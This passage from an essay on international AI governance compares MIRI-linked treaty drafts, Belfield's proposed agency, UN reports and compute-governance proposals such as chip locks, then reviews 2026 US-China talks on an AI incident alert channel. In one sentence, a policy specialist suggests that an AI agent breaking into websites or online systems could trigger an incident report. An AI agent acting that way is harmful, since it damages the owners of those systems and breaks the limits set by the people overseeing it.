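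He also warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to smuggled chips and services that nobody monitors. If he is right, cutting off a country's chips as a penalty could also leave the monitor unable to see what that country is doing. His evidence comes from export controls and from company staff who use prohibited AI tools. It shows that people get round restrictions, but not how a state would respond to a treaty penalty it could end by complying.

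### Whether the monitor should have powers of its own

Scher and colleagues, like Belfield, favour an international body with a limited role. Scher and colleagues would centralise only the functions that have to be central. They expect powerful states to join only if an agreement serves their security and economic interests, and a body that could punish those states would make joining less attractive. Belfield's agency would certify countries and leave the chip ban to a separate agreement. This separation could help governments to trust the inspectors, as in the nuclear case.

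According to a summary of an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), one of the same MIRI researchers proposed a stronger international institution that would both monitor AI development and enforce bans on large training runs. Three months later, the draft he wrote with his colleagues left enforcement to states, citing the current power of the United States and China in AI. The change may be smaller than it looks, since a short summary can use "enforce" loosely.

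In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI did not recommend setting up an agency with enforcement powers at that time, but it thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules, enforcement and verification fail without one another. People ignore rules that nobody enforces, and cheat in secret if nobody checks. It compares enforcement to taxation, where employers withhold some tax before workers are paid and the authorities collect the rest after an audit finds a shortfall. For AI, a lock on a chip could prevent a forbidden run, and regulators could later fine a data centre that bypassed the lock.

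This is a good argument for having all three functions, but it does not show whether one institution should perform them. A tax office, for example, audits people and collects money from them, and people can challenge it in court. The United States and China have not accepted a court that could hear such challenges under an AI agreement.

A body with strong powers would also need governments to carry out its orders, so supporters of a weaker body can fairly argue that those powers would be mostly nominal. But the penalties they propose also depend on the same governments.

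The MIRI-linked drafts do not fully separate monitoring from enforcement either. In both, the technical staff can pause a declared training run, which is a form of enforcement because it forces a company to stop. A pause may be easier to accept than sanctions because it comes early, affects one project, and involves no accusation that a government broke the treaty. It could also be much faster than a vote on a penalty, which matters if a run lasts a few weeks.

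Even ordering a pause requires judgement, because staff may do so when a model shows "worrisome" abilities, and the drafts leave them to decide which abilities qualify. A developer that stood to lose millions from a pause would have good reason to press them to decide in its favour.

The drafts also differ in how well they keep a country from blocking a decision against its own company. The agency's staff could pause an American run without America's consent, although the Council oversees their work. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States could veto the pause, overruling the inspectors in a case about its own company. China's best protection would be to refuse approval before the run began, when it would know less about the model.

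### What governments have accepted

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to submit to an international monitor. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, which are the main penalty in Belfield's plan and an important one for Scher and colleagues.

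At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel and hold a regular dialogue. The White House expected the next meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the talks and the channel.

Under such a channel, each government would report on itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree which ones to pass on. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security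 Council, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

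On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and gives foreign inspectors no right of access. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members who assess existing research but cannot inspect data centres.

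The incident channel could still be a first step towards one of the drafts. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add limits later. Belfield would start with joint testing of frontier models and try out data centre inspections only later. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished their draft in conference proceedings in July, they still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.
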